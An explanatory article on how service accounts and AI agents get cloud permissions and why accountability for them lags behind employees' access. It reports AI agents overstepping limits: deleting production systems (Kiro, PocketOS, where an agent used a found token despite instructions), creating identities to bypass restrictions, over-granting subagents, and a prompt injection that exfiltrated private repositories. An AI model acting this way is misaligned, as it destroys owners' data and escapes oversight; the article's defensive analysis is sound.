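# Service accounts and AI agents with employee-level cloud permissions, and who answers for what they do

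## Cloud identities, and how companies govern an employee's access

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure rents out storage, computing power and databases over the internet. People use these services, and so do programs such as nightly backup jobs, websites that fetch pictures, and tools that install new versions of other software. Before carrying out a request, the provider has to establish who or what is making it and whether that person or program has permission. This is usually called identity and access management, or IAM. Until a few years ago, according to the trade publication SC Media, companies built their IAM programmes around employees. That focus on employees is behind much of the difficulty in managing software's access.

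Companies now also give cloud access to AI agents, software in which a language model chooses at run time which tools to use and which actions to take towards a goal. For example, an engineer at a company that pays for cloud storage by the gigabyte might set up an agent to report each week on which storage is growing and to delete files nobody needs any more. The agent must be able to list and read files across the company and delete some of them. The engineer holds much the same permissions, but hers are tied to a manager, a personnel file and, eventually, a last working day.

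### What happens when a program calls the cloud

When the storage agent tries to delete an old log file, the provider first has to recognise the sender. A principal is anything the provider can recognise and grant permissions to, whether a person, a program or a role. A credential is what the principal presents to prove who it is. People mostly use passwords and a second factor such as a phone, while programs use keys, certificates or access tokens. A key is a secret that works until someone withdraws it, while an access token is usually short-lived and specifies what its holder may do. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program can obtain short-lived credentials, often automatically from the platform it runs on, or it can use a stored key to sign a statement and exchange that for a token. Google advises against stored keys wherever an alternative exists.

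Policies are written rules that allow or deny named actions on named resources. AWS's *How IAM works* explains how AWS applies them. AWS gathers the request into a "request context": the action (delete), the resource (this file), the principal, circumstances such as the network address and the time, and data about the resource such as its labels. It then looks for the policies that apply. AWS refuses the request unless a policy allows the action, and a policy that explicitly denies the action overrides any that allow it. A company can also set outer limits for one principal or for the whole organisation. These limits grant no permissions, but an action must also fall within them to be allowed.

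AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes this in terms of sets. Within one account, the permissions attached to the principal and those attached to the resource add up (a union). An outer limit on the principal's own permissions leaves only the overlap between that limit and those permissions (an intersection). So if one policy lets the storage agent read every folder and another, attached to the log folder, lets it delete files there, the agent can do both. A company-wide rule against deleting payroll files would still prevent the agent from deleting them.

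An audit log is the cloud provider's record of which principal made which request, and when. AWS logs authenticated requests in a service called CloudTrail, with information about who made each one.

Requests from engineers and programs go through the same access check. The request context has fields for the network address and the time, but not for the reason behind the request or the person responsible for the principal. A company that wants that information has to record it elsewhere.

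A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited session. The engineer might work with modest permissions all day and take on a storage administrator's role for an hour. (On Google Cloud, "role" means the set of permissions itself, which an administrator grants to a principal.) A service account is an account that a program uses to call other systems. Google Cloud customers commonly attach the account to the machine that runs the program, which lets every application on that machine use the account's permissions. As Google Cloud points out, a service account is also a resource, so other principals, including people, can receive permission to act as it.

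The term "non-human identity" covers any identity or credential used by software rather than a person, such as a service account, an API key, an OAuth app (an application to which a user or organisation has granted limited access without sharing a password) or an AI agent. *Defining Non-Human Identity* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that the term should cover only things that can both prove their identity and receive permissions. Under this definition, a key is a means of proving identity, and one program may hold several keys. Withdrawing one key therefore does not remove the identity behind it, and a published count of non-human identities may include the same program two or three times.

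### An employee's access from hiring to departure

Companies have had decades to work out how to manage employees' access. Microsoft's identity product, Entra, is a useful example because its documentation specifies which event triggers which step. Microsoft's *What are lifecycle workflows?* identifies three events in an employee's time at a company: joining, moving between jobs and leaving.

The engineer's access begins before she arrives. The personnel department enters her hire date in its system, and a mapping provided by Microsoft copies the date into the directory that holds user accounts. The date triggers automated workflows, so nobody in the IT department has to remember to start them. In the example from Microsoft's deployment guide, a workflow emails a new salesperson's manager two days before the salesperson's first day. Another template enables the new employee's account and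 adds the employee to the right groups.

This gives her the basics. To administer storage she needs more, and she has to request it herself by asking for an "access package", Microsoft's term for a bundle of permissions. According to Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package*, a company can send such requests to the requester's manager, whom the software identifies from the manager field in her profile. If it finds no manager, the request goes to a substitute. The company can require a written justification from both the requester and the approver, and a request that nobody approves in time expires. Microsoft's *Approve or deny access requests in entitlement management* lists what the approver sees, including the business justification and, if the requester gave them, the start and end dates for the access. The decision therefore leaves a record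 with a name, a reason and sometimes an end date.

These decisions are subject to separation of duties, which Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, explains as making sure that no individual has all the permissions a malicious act would require. Datadog's rule for Google Cloud is that no user should hold both the role for administering service accounts and the role for using them. In Entra, approvers cannot approve their own requests, and a company can add second and third approval stages, such as the owner of a confidential database followed by a security reviewer. But Microsoft warns that, depending on the settings, Entra may skip the approval stage when a manager requests access on an employee's behalf and is also the approver.

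In a scheduled access review, a responsible person confirms or removes each of the engineer's permissions. Her manager is a natural choice, having knowledge of what she works on. If the engineer changes department, the change in her record can start a workflow that notifies the manager, removes her from selected groups and requests the access package for her new job. When she resigns, the personnel system passes on an end date. Microsoft's workflow templates can remove her from some groups before she leaves, disable her account when she leaves and delete it later, and email the manager before, on and after her last day. Another template, for dismissals, runs immediately.

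Companies can set all this up, but not all of them do. Administrators can choose not to require a justification, and Microsoft's guide lists completed hire and leave dates as a prerequisite. But one great strength of the arrangement is that other people have their own reasons to keep those dates accurate, since a company has to know who has left in order to stop paying them.

### The same steps for a service account

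Now the engineer creates a service account for the storage agent. The table compares the two at a company that has added no special process for software.

| Step | What sets it off for an employee | What sets it off for a service account |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The hire date in the personnel system | A developer's command or a deployment script |
| Approval | The employee's request, which goes to the manager | No trigger |
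| Recorded reason | The request form | No trigger; the creator may fill in a free-text field |
| Separation of duties | Each request, since approver and requester must differ | No trigger where one engineer creates the account, grants its permissions and uses it |
| Periodic review | The calendar | No trigger until someone puts the account on a review list |
| Change of job | A new department in the personnel record | No trigger; a program can take on new work with no record of it |
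| Departure | The leave date | No trigger, or at best the removal of the machine or application |

Software has no personnel record or departure date, which explains most of the right-hand column. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes this to the fact that technical events, not business processes, create these identities, as when someone deploys an application, a pipeline runs, or a system under load starts extra copies of itself. In one of its examples, a team disbands but the account for its batch job goes on reading data. In another, a company replaces the pipeline that installs its software, but the old pipeline's identity keeps its access to the live systems.

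The separation from employees is partly deliberate. *Google Cloud Best practices for using service accounts in deployment pipelines* (2022) lists as an advantage that a pipeline with a service account keeps working after the person who wrote its code has left the organisation. This is surely right, since payroll should not stop because a programmer has changed jobs. But the same separation also keeps forgotten programs running, and the provider has no way to distinguish them from useful ones.

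Software arguably has a life cycle too, though a technical one. Google Cloud advises companies to treat a service account as part of the application or machine it serves, manage the two as one unit, and disable the account as soon as the machine is gone. This works well for some identities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Azure's managed identities and AWS's instance profiles follow the life cycle of the infrastructure they belong to, so the end of a virtual machine can serve the same purpose as an employee's leaving date. The approach works less well when several applications share an account, because the others may still need it after one is retired. It also doesn't help when an application keeps running after its purpose has gone. The storage agent, for example, could go on tidying for years after the company has stopped reading its reports.

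Google suggests using a service account's display name or description to record its purpose and a contact. This is better than nothing, but the contact's name is only text in a field. It doesn't feed an approval process the way an employee's manager field does, and it will still be there after the contact has left.

### The accountability gap

Software lacks four things that normally come with an employee's access, and these missing steps together make up the accountability gap.

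1. A responsible person, who answers for the access as a manager answers for a member of staff.
2. A recorded reason, which states what the access is for.
3. A review, in which someone compares the permissions with that reason at intervals.
4. Dependable withdrawal, so that access ends when the reason does, whether or not anyone remembers.

These parts depend on one another. A reviewer who finds no recorded reason for a permission can only guess whether it is still necessary, and without a responsible person there may be no reviewer. Withdrawing access is the part most affected when the others are missing. Philip Shteyn, chief technology officer of the security company Offroad, told SC Media that organisations often do not know who owns a non-human identity, why it exists or, above all, what would break if they removed it. An administrator without that information will usually, and understandably,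 leave the account alone.

Microsoft's *Securing workload identities* acknowledges that the identities applications use often have no formal lifecycle process. Microsoft's guidance on service accounts tells companies to record each account's owner, purpose, review interval and maximum lifetime before creating it, which is nearly the same list as the one above. But somebody has to fill in this record and keep it current in a separate database, and there is no equivalent of the payroll department to notice when it is wrong. The number of accounts makes this harder, since by most industry estimates non-human identities far outnumber employees.

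### What an agent adds

An ordinary clean-up script that deletes every log file older than ninety days would have the same gap, because nothing described so far depends on the language model. But someone could read the script and know what it was going to do.

Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, uses the AI company Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, language models and tools follow paths that a programmer set in advance, while in an agent, the model decides how to accomplish the task as it goes. The storage agent might open a folder and find a note that reads "safe to remove after the audit", then search for evidence that the audit is over and delete the folder, even though its developer never saw the note or wrote a rule about audits. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs.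 A credential can therefore identify the agent making a request without guaranteeing what the agent will do next.

This weakens two ordinary safeguards. The first is the recorded reason for access. "Deletes logs older than ninety days" fully describes what a script does, but a reason written for an agent, such as "removes storage nobody needs", leaves most of the decisions open. The second is monitoring for unusual behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that new behaviour is a warning sign in a service account but normal for an agent.

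An agent can also create new identities without any person deciding that it should. Dern describes a hypothetical agent that a company uses to cut its Azure bill. Developers let it stop idle machines and, by mistake, also let it change access rules. When it finds a machine it isn't allowed to stop, it creates a new identity with the necessary permission, uses it and never deletes it. The article comes from Oasis Security, which sells products for managing non-human identities, but the scenario requires only that a permission be granted too broadly.

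Agents can also delegate work to other agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes agents that split a task into parts and start subordinate agents to carry them out in parallel, each with its own permissions and its own record. According to the paper, this spreads responsibility among the developers, the deploying organisation, the instruction and the permissions, whereas attribution is straightforward for a human employee. Internal investigations show that attribution is harder than that for employees too, but an investigation into an employee's conduct at least starts with a named person.

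*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that mature standards can already close three gaps that stop an organisation from tracing an agent to an accountable party: the agent uses a shared account, it serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system never linked it to anyone. Otsuka and colleagues think the gaps they identify are structural and that more engineering effort alone will not close them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different problems. Linking an agent to a named owner only requires record-keeping, which a company could do this week. Following responsibility down a chain of agents is harder. If the storage agent hands the archive to a helper, and the helper deletes last year's invoices, a register can list the engineer as owner of both agents, but it cannot show whether the decision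 to delete began with her instruction, with the first agent or with a note in somebody's folder.

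## How service accounts and AI agents get cloud permissions

Before the storage agent can list any files, somebody has to give it a credential that the cloud provider will accept. This usually happens in one of six ways, which differ in who makes the decision and how much of it anyone could reconstruct a year later. The details below are mostly from AWS, but Google Cloud and Azure have close equivalents under other names.

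| Route | Who decides | What the provider issues | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key in a file | Anyone who may create keys for that account | A secret that works until someone withdraws it | The key's creation and later requests, but not who copied the key |
| A role on a server, container or function | The role's author and the developer who attaches it | Temporary credentials | The log entry for creating or changing the server or function |
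| Federation | The administrator who writes the rule for accepting outside tokens | A short session for each run | An entry for each exchange |
| Consent to an OAuth app | A user, or an administrator for the whole organisation | An access token, often with a second token to renew it | The consent itself |
| A coding assistant on a laptop | The developer, in a settings file | Often nothing new | Requests in the developer's name |
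| A hosted agent | Whoever creates the agent and names its role | Temporary credentials | The log entry for creating the agent |

### A key in a file

The quickest route is a long-lived key. The engineer creates an IAM user, AWS's name for an account with its own permanent credentials, and requests an access key. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* describes the key as a pair of strings, an identifier and a secret, which a program uses together to sign its requests. AWS displays the secret only once, so she has to save it immediately. AWS tells customers not to put it in the application's files, and the obvious alternative, the credentials file that AWS's own tools read, stores it in plain text.

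According to AWS's *Secure access keys*, anyone with both strings of the key can act as that account until somebody revokes the key by hand. If a colleague copies the storage agent's key into a second script, AWS receives requests from two programs under one name and can use little besides the network address to tell them apart.

Many of these keys are old. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) draws on data from thousands of the company's customers. Among AWS users with an active key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. On Azure, it has fallen since 2024, to about 13%.

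People now also leave keys in the configuration files of AI agents. Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for finding and calling them, and a configuration file tells the agent which tools to connect to. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. These include keys for many kinds of services, so the number for cloud accounts alone must be smaller. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, puts much of the blame on popular setup guides that recommend pasting the key straight into the file.

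Experienced administrators also expose credentials. In May 2026, Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public GitHub repository containing credentials to several highly privileged accounts on AWS GovCloud, the part of AWS reserved for government work.

### A role attached to a server or function

A program that runs inside the cloud doesn't need a stored key. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, someone creates a role, specifies which services can assume it, and lists the actions and resources it covers. An engineer then attaches the role to a virtual server, and the program on that server fetches temporary credentials, so the engineer never handles a secret. Any later change to the role applies to every server that has it. This is convenient, but it also means that an agent running on one of those servers can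 gain permissions without anyone changing the agent itself.

Functions, small programs that the provider runs on demand, get their permissions in much the same way. The developer names a role in the request that creates the function. AWS refuses the request unless she has permission both to create functions and to "pass" that role. The function service then takes on the role each time the function runs.

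Without the check on passing a role, a person could give a service permissions they don't have themselves. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no permission to do anything in storage. If she can pass a storage role to a service, the service can do in storage what she can't. A program on AWS can therefore have wider access than the person who set it up, unless an administrator prevents it. AWS recommends limiting each person to an approved set of roles, such as those whose names begin with a certain prefix. It warns against using labels on the roles to set these limits, because the results are unreliable.

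Passing a role leaves no log entry of its own, because AWS treats it as a permission and not as a request. To find out who gave the storage agent its role, an investigator has to find the log entry from when the server or function was created or later changed, and read the role's name there. This works only if the company still has the logs.

### Exchanging an outside system's token

Suppose the engineer runs the agent every Monday from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for code stored on GitHub. GitHub's machines are outside her AWS account, so she can't attach a role to them. She could store an AWS key in GitHub or use federation, in which AWS accepts a signed statement from GitHub about which job is running.

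GitHub's *Configuring OpenID Connect in Amazon Web Services* describes how a GitHub job exchanges a token for AWS credentials. The job's `id-token: write` setting lets it obtain a signed token from GitHub for each run but, despite the name, doesn't let it write to anything. A ready-made component sends the token to AWS. If the token meets the conditions in the role's trust policy, which defines who may take on the role, AWS returns short-lived credentials.

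Those conditions are needed because GitHub signs tokens for all its customers, and the signature alone doesn't show that a job belongs to this company. GitHub tells customers to define at least one condition that keeps untrusted repositories out. In a sample policy from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, AWS accepts a token only if its subject field names one particular repository and one branch (a line of versions of the code).

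An administrator writes this rule once. After that, anyone who can change the code on that branch can run code with the role's permissions, without needing approval from whoever manages cloud access. For an agent, "the code" may well include the model's written instructions. A colleague who rewords "delete old logs" as "delete old files" changes what the agent will use the role to delete, without editing anything in AWS.

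Use of federation varies by cloud provider. Among its customers that use GitHub Actions, Datadog found that 54% of those on AWS relied on federation alone, compared with 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure. Federation is safer than the long-lived keys it is meant to replace, but setting it up doesn't delete them, and another 52% of the Azure customers used both.

### Consent to an OAuth app

An outside application can also request access directly from a user. It sends her to the provider's sign-in page, which lists the permissions the application requests. If she accepts, the provider gives the application a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token. Often it also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without requesting her approval again.

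An application's reach depends on the kind of permission it has. In Microsoft Entra, some permissions let the application act only as the signed-in user, so it can open only the files that user can open. Others let it act by itself across the whole organisation, and these need an administrator's consent. Entra's audit log has an entry for the consent, which makes it a better record of the original decision than a pasted key.

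The storage agent would get its permissions this way if the company bought it from a vendor and kept its files in a service such as Google Drive or SharePoint. The consent page would show the engineer that the agent could edit and delete files, but the wording would be the same whether it removed ten old drafts a month or ten thousand. The refresh token can also keep working long after she consents, which makes such tokens attractive to thieves.

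### A coding assistant with the developer's own credentials

A coding assistant is an agent that writes and runs code on a developer's machine, such as AWS's Kiro or Anthropic's Claude Code. Nobody has to issue it a credential, because the developer's own are already on the laptop. AWS describes how the assistant gets at them in its security guidance on agents and MCP. The assistant connects to an MCP server, a program that offers it tools, and the MCP server needs AWS credentials to do anything in AWS. The developer chooses which ones in a file called `mcp.json`. In AWS's example the deciding line is this:

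`"AWS_PROFILE": "agent-dev-role"`

A profile is a label for a set of credentials on that machine. If the engineer replaces `agent-dev-role` with the name of her administrator profile, the same agent with the same instructions can do whatever she can do as an administrator. She needs no one's approval to edit the file, and AWS receives no request showing that she changed the profile. For MCP servers that AWS runs itself, she chooses the profile with a `--profile` setting in the same file.

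AWS reports that developers who are left to choose an agent's credentials often pick their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a role for production, the live systems that customers use. These roles already exist and work. A narrow role has to be created, and the engineer has to work out in advance which actions the agent will need, which is hard when the model chooses them at run time. Feedback probably makes this worse, because the engineer sees an agent with too little permission fail within minutes, while one with too much runs smoothly for months. Managers may also add pressure. Jacobs writes in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon had reportedly set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI coding tools every week.

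AWS objects to agents inheriting an employee's credentials because her employer granted them on the assumption that she would use her judgement. Her role lets her delete anything in storage because she can recognise live data and knows what would break. An agent with the same role can make thousands of requests in seconds without this knowledge. In one of AWS's hypothetical cases, which closely resembles that of the storage agent, an agent analysing storage costs wrongly concludes that data in constant use is unused and deletes it to save money.

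Choosing the profile carefully doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the line in `mcp.json` governs only what the agent does through that MCP server. Coding assistants can usually also run commands in a terminal, and a delete command run there goes directly to AWS with whatever credentials the developer has available. If the engineer gives the agent a read-only profile but leaves her administrator session open, the agent may still be able to delete resources. AWS suggests removing such general-purpose tools from agents that can work entirely through MCP. This is good advice for the storage agent but hard to apply to a coding assistant, which does much of its work by running commands.

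### The Cost Explorer outage

AWS itself had an outage involving this route in December 2025. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's two regions (separate groups of data centres) in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, and Amazon disputed its account the next day.

*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, relays the newspaper's report, which drew on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS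 would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise.

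The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. The newspaper's sources described an earlier one involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

The two versions of the December event differ in tone but agree that an AI tool was in use and that the permissions were too broad for the job, although Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence. Amazon says it later made peer review mandatory for production access, which is consistent with the report that the engineers had worked without a second approval. It remains unclear whether Kiro deleted the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes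 that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it.

They disagree about the cause. Amazon is right that the role made the damage possible and that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but that doesn't show how likely an engineer would have been to choose it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither side published figures to settle this. Amazon's statement is also in tension with AWS's advice to its own customers, which treats an agent using a person's role as a distinct danger precisely because the person's judgement is missing. The advice does support Amazon's remedy, which is to narrow the role.

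Kiro's approval prompt doesn't support the "any tool" argument, because someone had either turned the prompt off or approved the action. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, which suggests they had turned it off.

Peer review restores the separation of duties, a safeguard that companies already apply to employees. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without it, "AI or not". How much it helps with agents depends on what the reviewer has to approve. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access and not each change, an agent that inherits that access could still delete the environment on its own. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether its peer review rule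 covers production access for an agent.

In a separate dispute in March 2026, the Financial Times and Amazon disagreed over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that AWS wasn't involved and that only one incident involved AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On Amazon's account, the engineer was using their own permissions, so narrowing the tool's access would not have prevented the mistake.

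### A hosted agent under an execution role

If the engineer moves the storage agent off her laptop and onto a hosting service, such as AWS's Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, it stops depending on her credentials. AWS's *CreateAgentRuntime* lists an execution role, the role under which the agent will run, as a required field in the request to create an agent there. The person making the request also needs permission to pass a role, according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*. Servers and functions have the same arrangement, with the same safeguard against Alice.

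A required role field ensures that an agent has a role, but a developer can fill it without considering what permissions the role grants. Classmethod's *Deploy AI agents to Runtime with [Amazon Bedrock AgentCore]* shows AWS's starter toolkit prompting the developer to press Enter to create an execution role automatically or to supply an existing one. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes the same two options, though AWS now directs users of the toolkit to a newer one. A developer who presses Enter gets the permissions AWS considered sensible by default, without knowing anything about the particular agent.

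AWS's ready-made policy for AgentCore administrators doesn't include permission to create roles, so anyone who wants the web console to generate an execution role must get that permission separately. At a careful company, the engineer won't have it. She has to ask an administrator for a new role or use an existing one, which is quicker. A restriction meant to prevent careless role creation can therefore encourage people to reuse old roles with broad permissions.

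The execution role applies to everything the agent does. According to AWS, the hosting configuration can't narrow the role for a single run, but the agent's own code can request a more restricted session for a particular task. If the storage agent reports weekly and deletes files monthly, it can delete files even in the weeks when it only needs to read them, unless its developer has written that code.

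### The storage agent over a year

A real agent is likely to use several of these routes in turn. The engineer first tests the storage agent on her laptop under her administrator profile. It works, and her manager asks for a report every Monday, so she moves the agent to GitHub Actions and, in a hurry, stores an access key there. Some months later a colleague sets up federation for all the team's jobs but leaves the key in place. Finally, the company moves its agents to AgentCore, and the engineer needs an execution role for hers. The safest way to avoid breaking the Monday report is to copy the agent's existing permissions, which came from her administrator profile.

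By the end of the year, the company has one agent with three sets of working permissions: the key, the role that GitHub's jobs can take on, and the execution role. The logs show when each was created but not why. Nobody decided that a reporting tool should be able to delete files across the whole company. The engineer had that permission for her own work, and the agent kept it through each move. If she had asked an administrator at the start for a role that could read all storage but delete only in the log folder, she would have waited perhaps a day or two, and every later copy would have had the same limits.

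## Why agents hold more permission than their task needs, and how to narrow it

Least privilege is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. Few people in security dispute it, but the storage agent, whose execution role was copied from an administrator's profile, has far more permissions than its task needs. To narrow the role, the engineer has to calculate what it actually allows and then decide what the agent needs, which may change from week to week.

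### How AWS computes what the agent may do

Suppose the role allows the agent to read, write and delete files in 40 buckets, AWS's name for its top-level storage containers. Three actions in 40 buckets make 120 action-and-bucket pairs. (AWS divides reading into smaller actions, such as listing a bucket and fetching a file, so a real count would be higher.)

Other layers can reduce that number. A permission boundary is AWS's name for the outer limit on a single role or user. A session policy is a limit that a program passes to AWS when it takes on a role, and it lasts only for that session. Organisation-wide limits cap either what the company's principals may do or what anyone may do to its resources. Within one account, the result is roughly:

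*effective permission = (role's policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation-wide limits) − explicit denials*

The symbol ∩ means overlap, so an action survives only if every layer allows it. A limit that the company hasn't set drops out of the calculation. For the storage agent, with no organisation-wide limits, it might go like this:

| Layer | What it allows | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
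| The role's policies | Read, write and delete in 40 buckets | 120 |
| Permission boundary | The same, except delete in 10 production buckets | 110 |
| Session policy | Read in one bucket | 1 |

The overlap between a policy and a boundary can be empty. In one of AWS's examples, a user called Shirley can do nothing in AWS because her policy only lets her create other users and her boundary doesn't allow that.

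The formula has exceptions, mostly because a resource's own policy can add to what the role's policies allow (AWS, 2025). If a bucket's policy allows an action for the agent's role, the boundary and the session policy must still allow it too. But if the bucket's policy allows the action for one particular session of the role, that session can take it even if the boundary and the session policy omit it. Only an explicit denial or an organisation-wide limit can then block it.

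If the boundary for the ten production buckets merely leaves out deletion, someone who can edit a bucket's policy could give that permission back to a named session. An administrator can prevent this by explicitly denying deletion in the boundary.

Some resources have a stricter rule. An encryption key's policy must allow a principal to use the key, and a role's trust policy must allow a principal to assume the role, whatever the principal's own policies permit. The account's root user, by contrast, has full access by default. Requests between accounts follow a different procedure.

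### How the excess builds up

Someone can work out the right permissions for an ordinary program by reading its code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes a tool that does this for small cloud functions. It finds every call to a cloud service, looks up the permission each call needs, and compares those permissions with the ones the developers granted. AWS points out that the same analysis of an agent shows only which tools it has.

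The storage agent needs different permissions on different runs. Every Monday it reads all 40 buckets, which takes 40 pairs. Once a month it also deletes old files from the log bucket, which brings the total to 41. Occasionally a colleague asks it to clear a finished project's bucket. That also takes 41 pairs, but the bucket changes each time and could be any of the 30 outside production. A fixed role that covers all of these runs needs 40 reads and 30 deletes, or 70 pairs. Even a carefully trimmed role therefore lets the agent delete files in 29 buckets unrelated to the clean-up it is doing.

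*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the same problem with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A user who signs in with one common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which involves changing code.

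Shared roles add to the excess because each must cover every program that uses it. New tools add to it as well. AWS notes that developers often add permissions as an agent gains capabilities but don't remove the old ones, so an agent that began with read-only access can gradually become able to write and delete across several services. Removing a permission carries the same risk as removing an unexplained account, because something may still need it, perhaps next December's run.

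Agents don't appear to be good at judging how much access a task needs. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes a test called AuthBench, in which coding agents write file-access policies and are scored on whether each policy allows enough and whether it allows too much. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that the agents frequently made both mistakes, and that in a separate test, models tended to give too much access to the subordinate agents they handed work to. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

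An agent may also be able to do more than its role's list of permissions shows. Like Alice with her passed role, it may be able to get around its own limits, for example by editing policies or creating credentials for other accounts. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count everything an agent can cause the system to do, directly or through a credential or tool it can use. For the storage agent, one permission to change access rules could matter more than all 120 pairs in the table.

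### Designing for what the agent could damage

AWS's first principle for agents is to assume that an agent may use any permission it has. An agent might misjudge which data is in use or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection). A compromised tool might also use the agent's credentials, even if the model behaves as intended. AWS therefore tells customers to consider how much damage an agent could do if it went beyond its task, as well as which permissions the task needs.

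Some experimental evidence supports this caution even when no attacker is involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents given a clean-up task destroyed a file called `.env.old`. Files with names like this often hold passwords and keys. An agent that takes "old" to mean "unwanted" is making much the same judgement as the storage agent does every month.

If the engineer asks only what the agent needs, she might let it delete files anywhere unwanted ones could turn up. To limit the damage it could do, she also has to find out which buckets the company couldn't rebuild and rule out deletion there. AWS doesn't object to agents having write or delete permissions, but it wants the company to choose deliberately which resources those permissions cover and to add safeguards.

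Read-only access can be dangerous too, especially combined with other permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which instructions in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack needed the agent to be able to read untrusted text, read private data and send information out. The storage agent may well have all three abilities if it reads files from across the company, including payroll, and emails its report to an outside contractor. Counting pairs doesn't reveal this risk, because read access to the payroll bucket counts the same as read access to old logs.

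### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane identified the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

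PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. The token could also delete production volumes, and Crane wrote that Railway's process for creating it gave no warning of this. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

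In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available. Railway also offered tokens for one workspace or project, which a customer could narrow further to one environment, and OAuth access with more detailed permissions for outside applications. Abdelwahab acknowledged that Railway's setup process hadn't made the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

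Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway says they can be limited by environment. Crane may be right about operations, since Abdelwahab distinguishes the ordinary tokens by where they work and mentions none that could manage domains but not delete volumes. A token limited to the production project would have kept the agent out of PocketOS's other projects, but it might still have let the agent delete this database.

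Narrowing the agent's own permissions would not have prevented this, because the agent used a credential it had found. Written rules didn't prevent it either. Crane said the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. He argued that such instructions are advice and that the service itself has to enforce the limits. Railway accepted the request because the token was valid, which supports his argument.

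Railway's main fix was to make deletion reversible. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. The interface now has the same 48-hour delay. This reduces the possible damage without changing anyone's permissions, and the engineer could protect the storage agent's buckets in a similar way. But it would not stop an agent from sending data to the wrong person.

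### The token behind the Amazon Q compromise

A token with too much permission is also useful to an attacker. In July 2025, an attacker put malicious code in the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds AWS's coding assistant to Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in the extension's build settings. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public code, and an automatic process included the change in version 1.84.0. Users received the malicious code, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS replaced the credentials and released a clean version.

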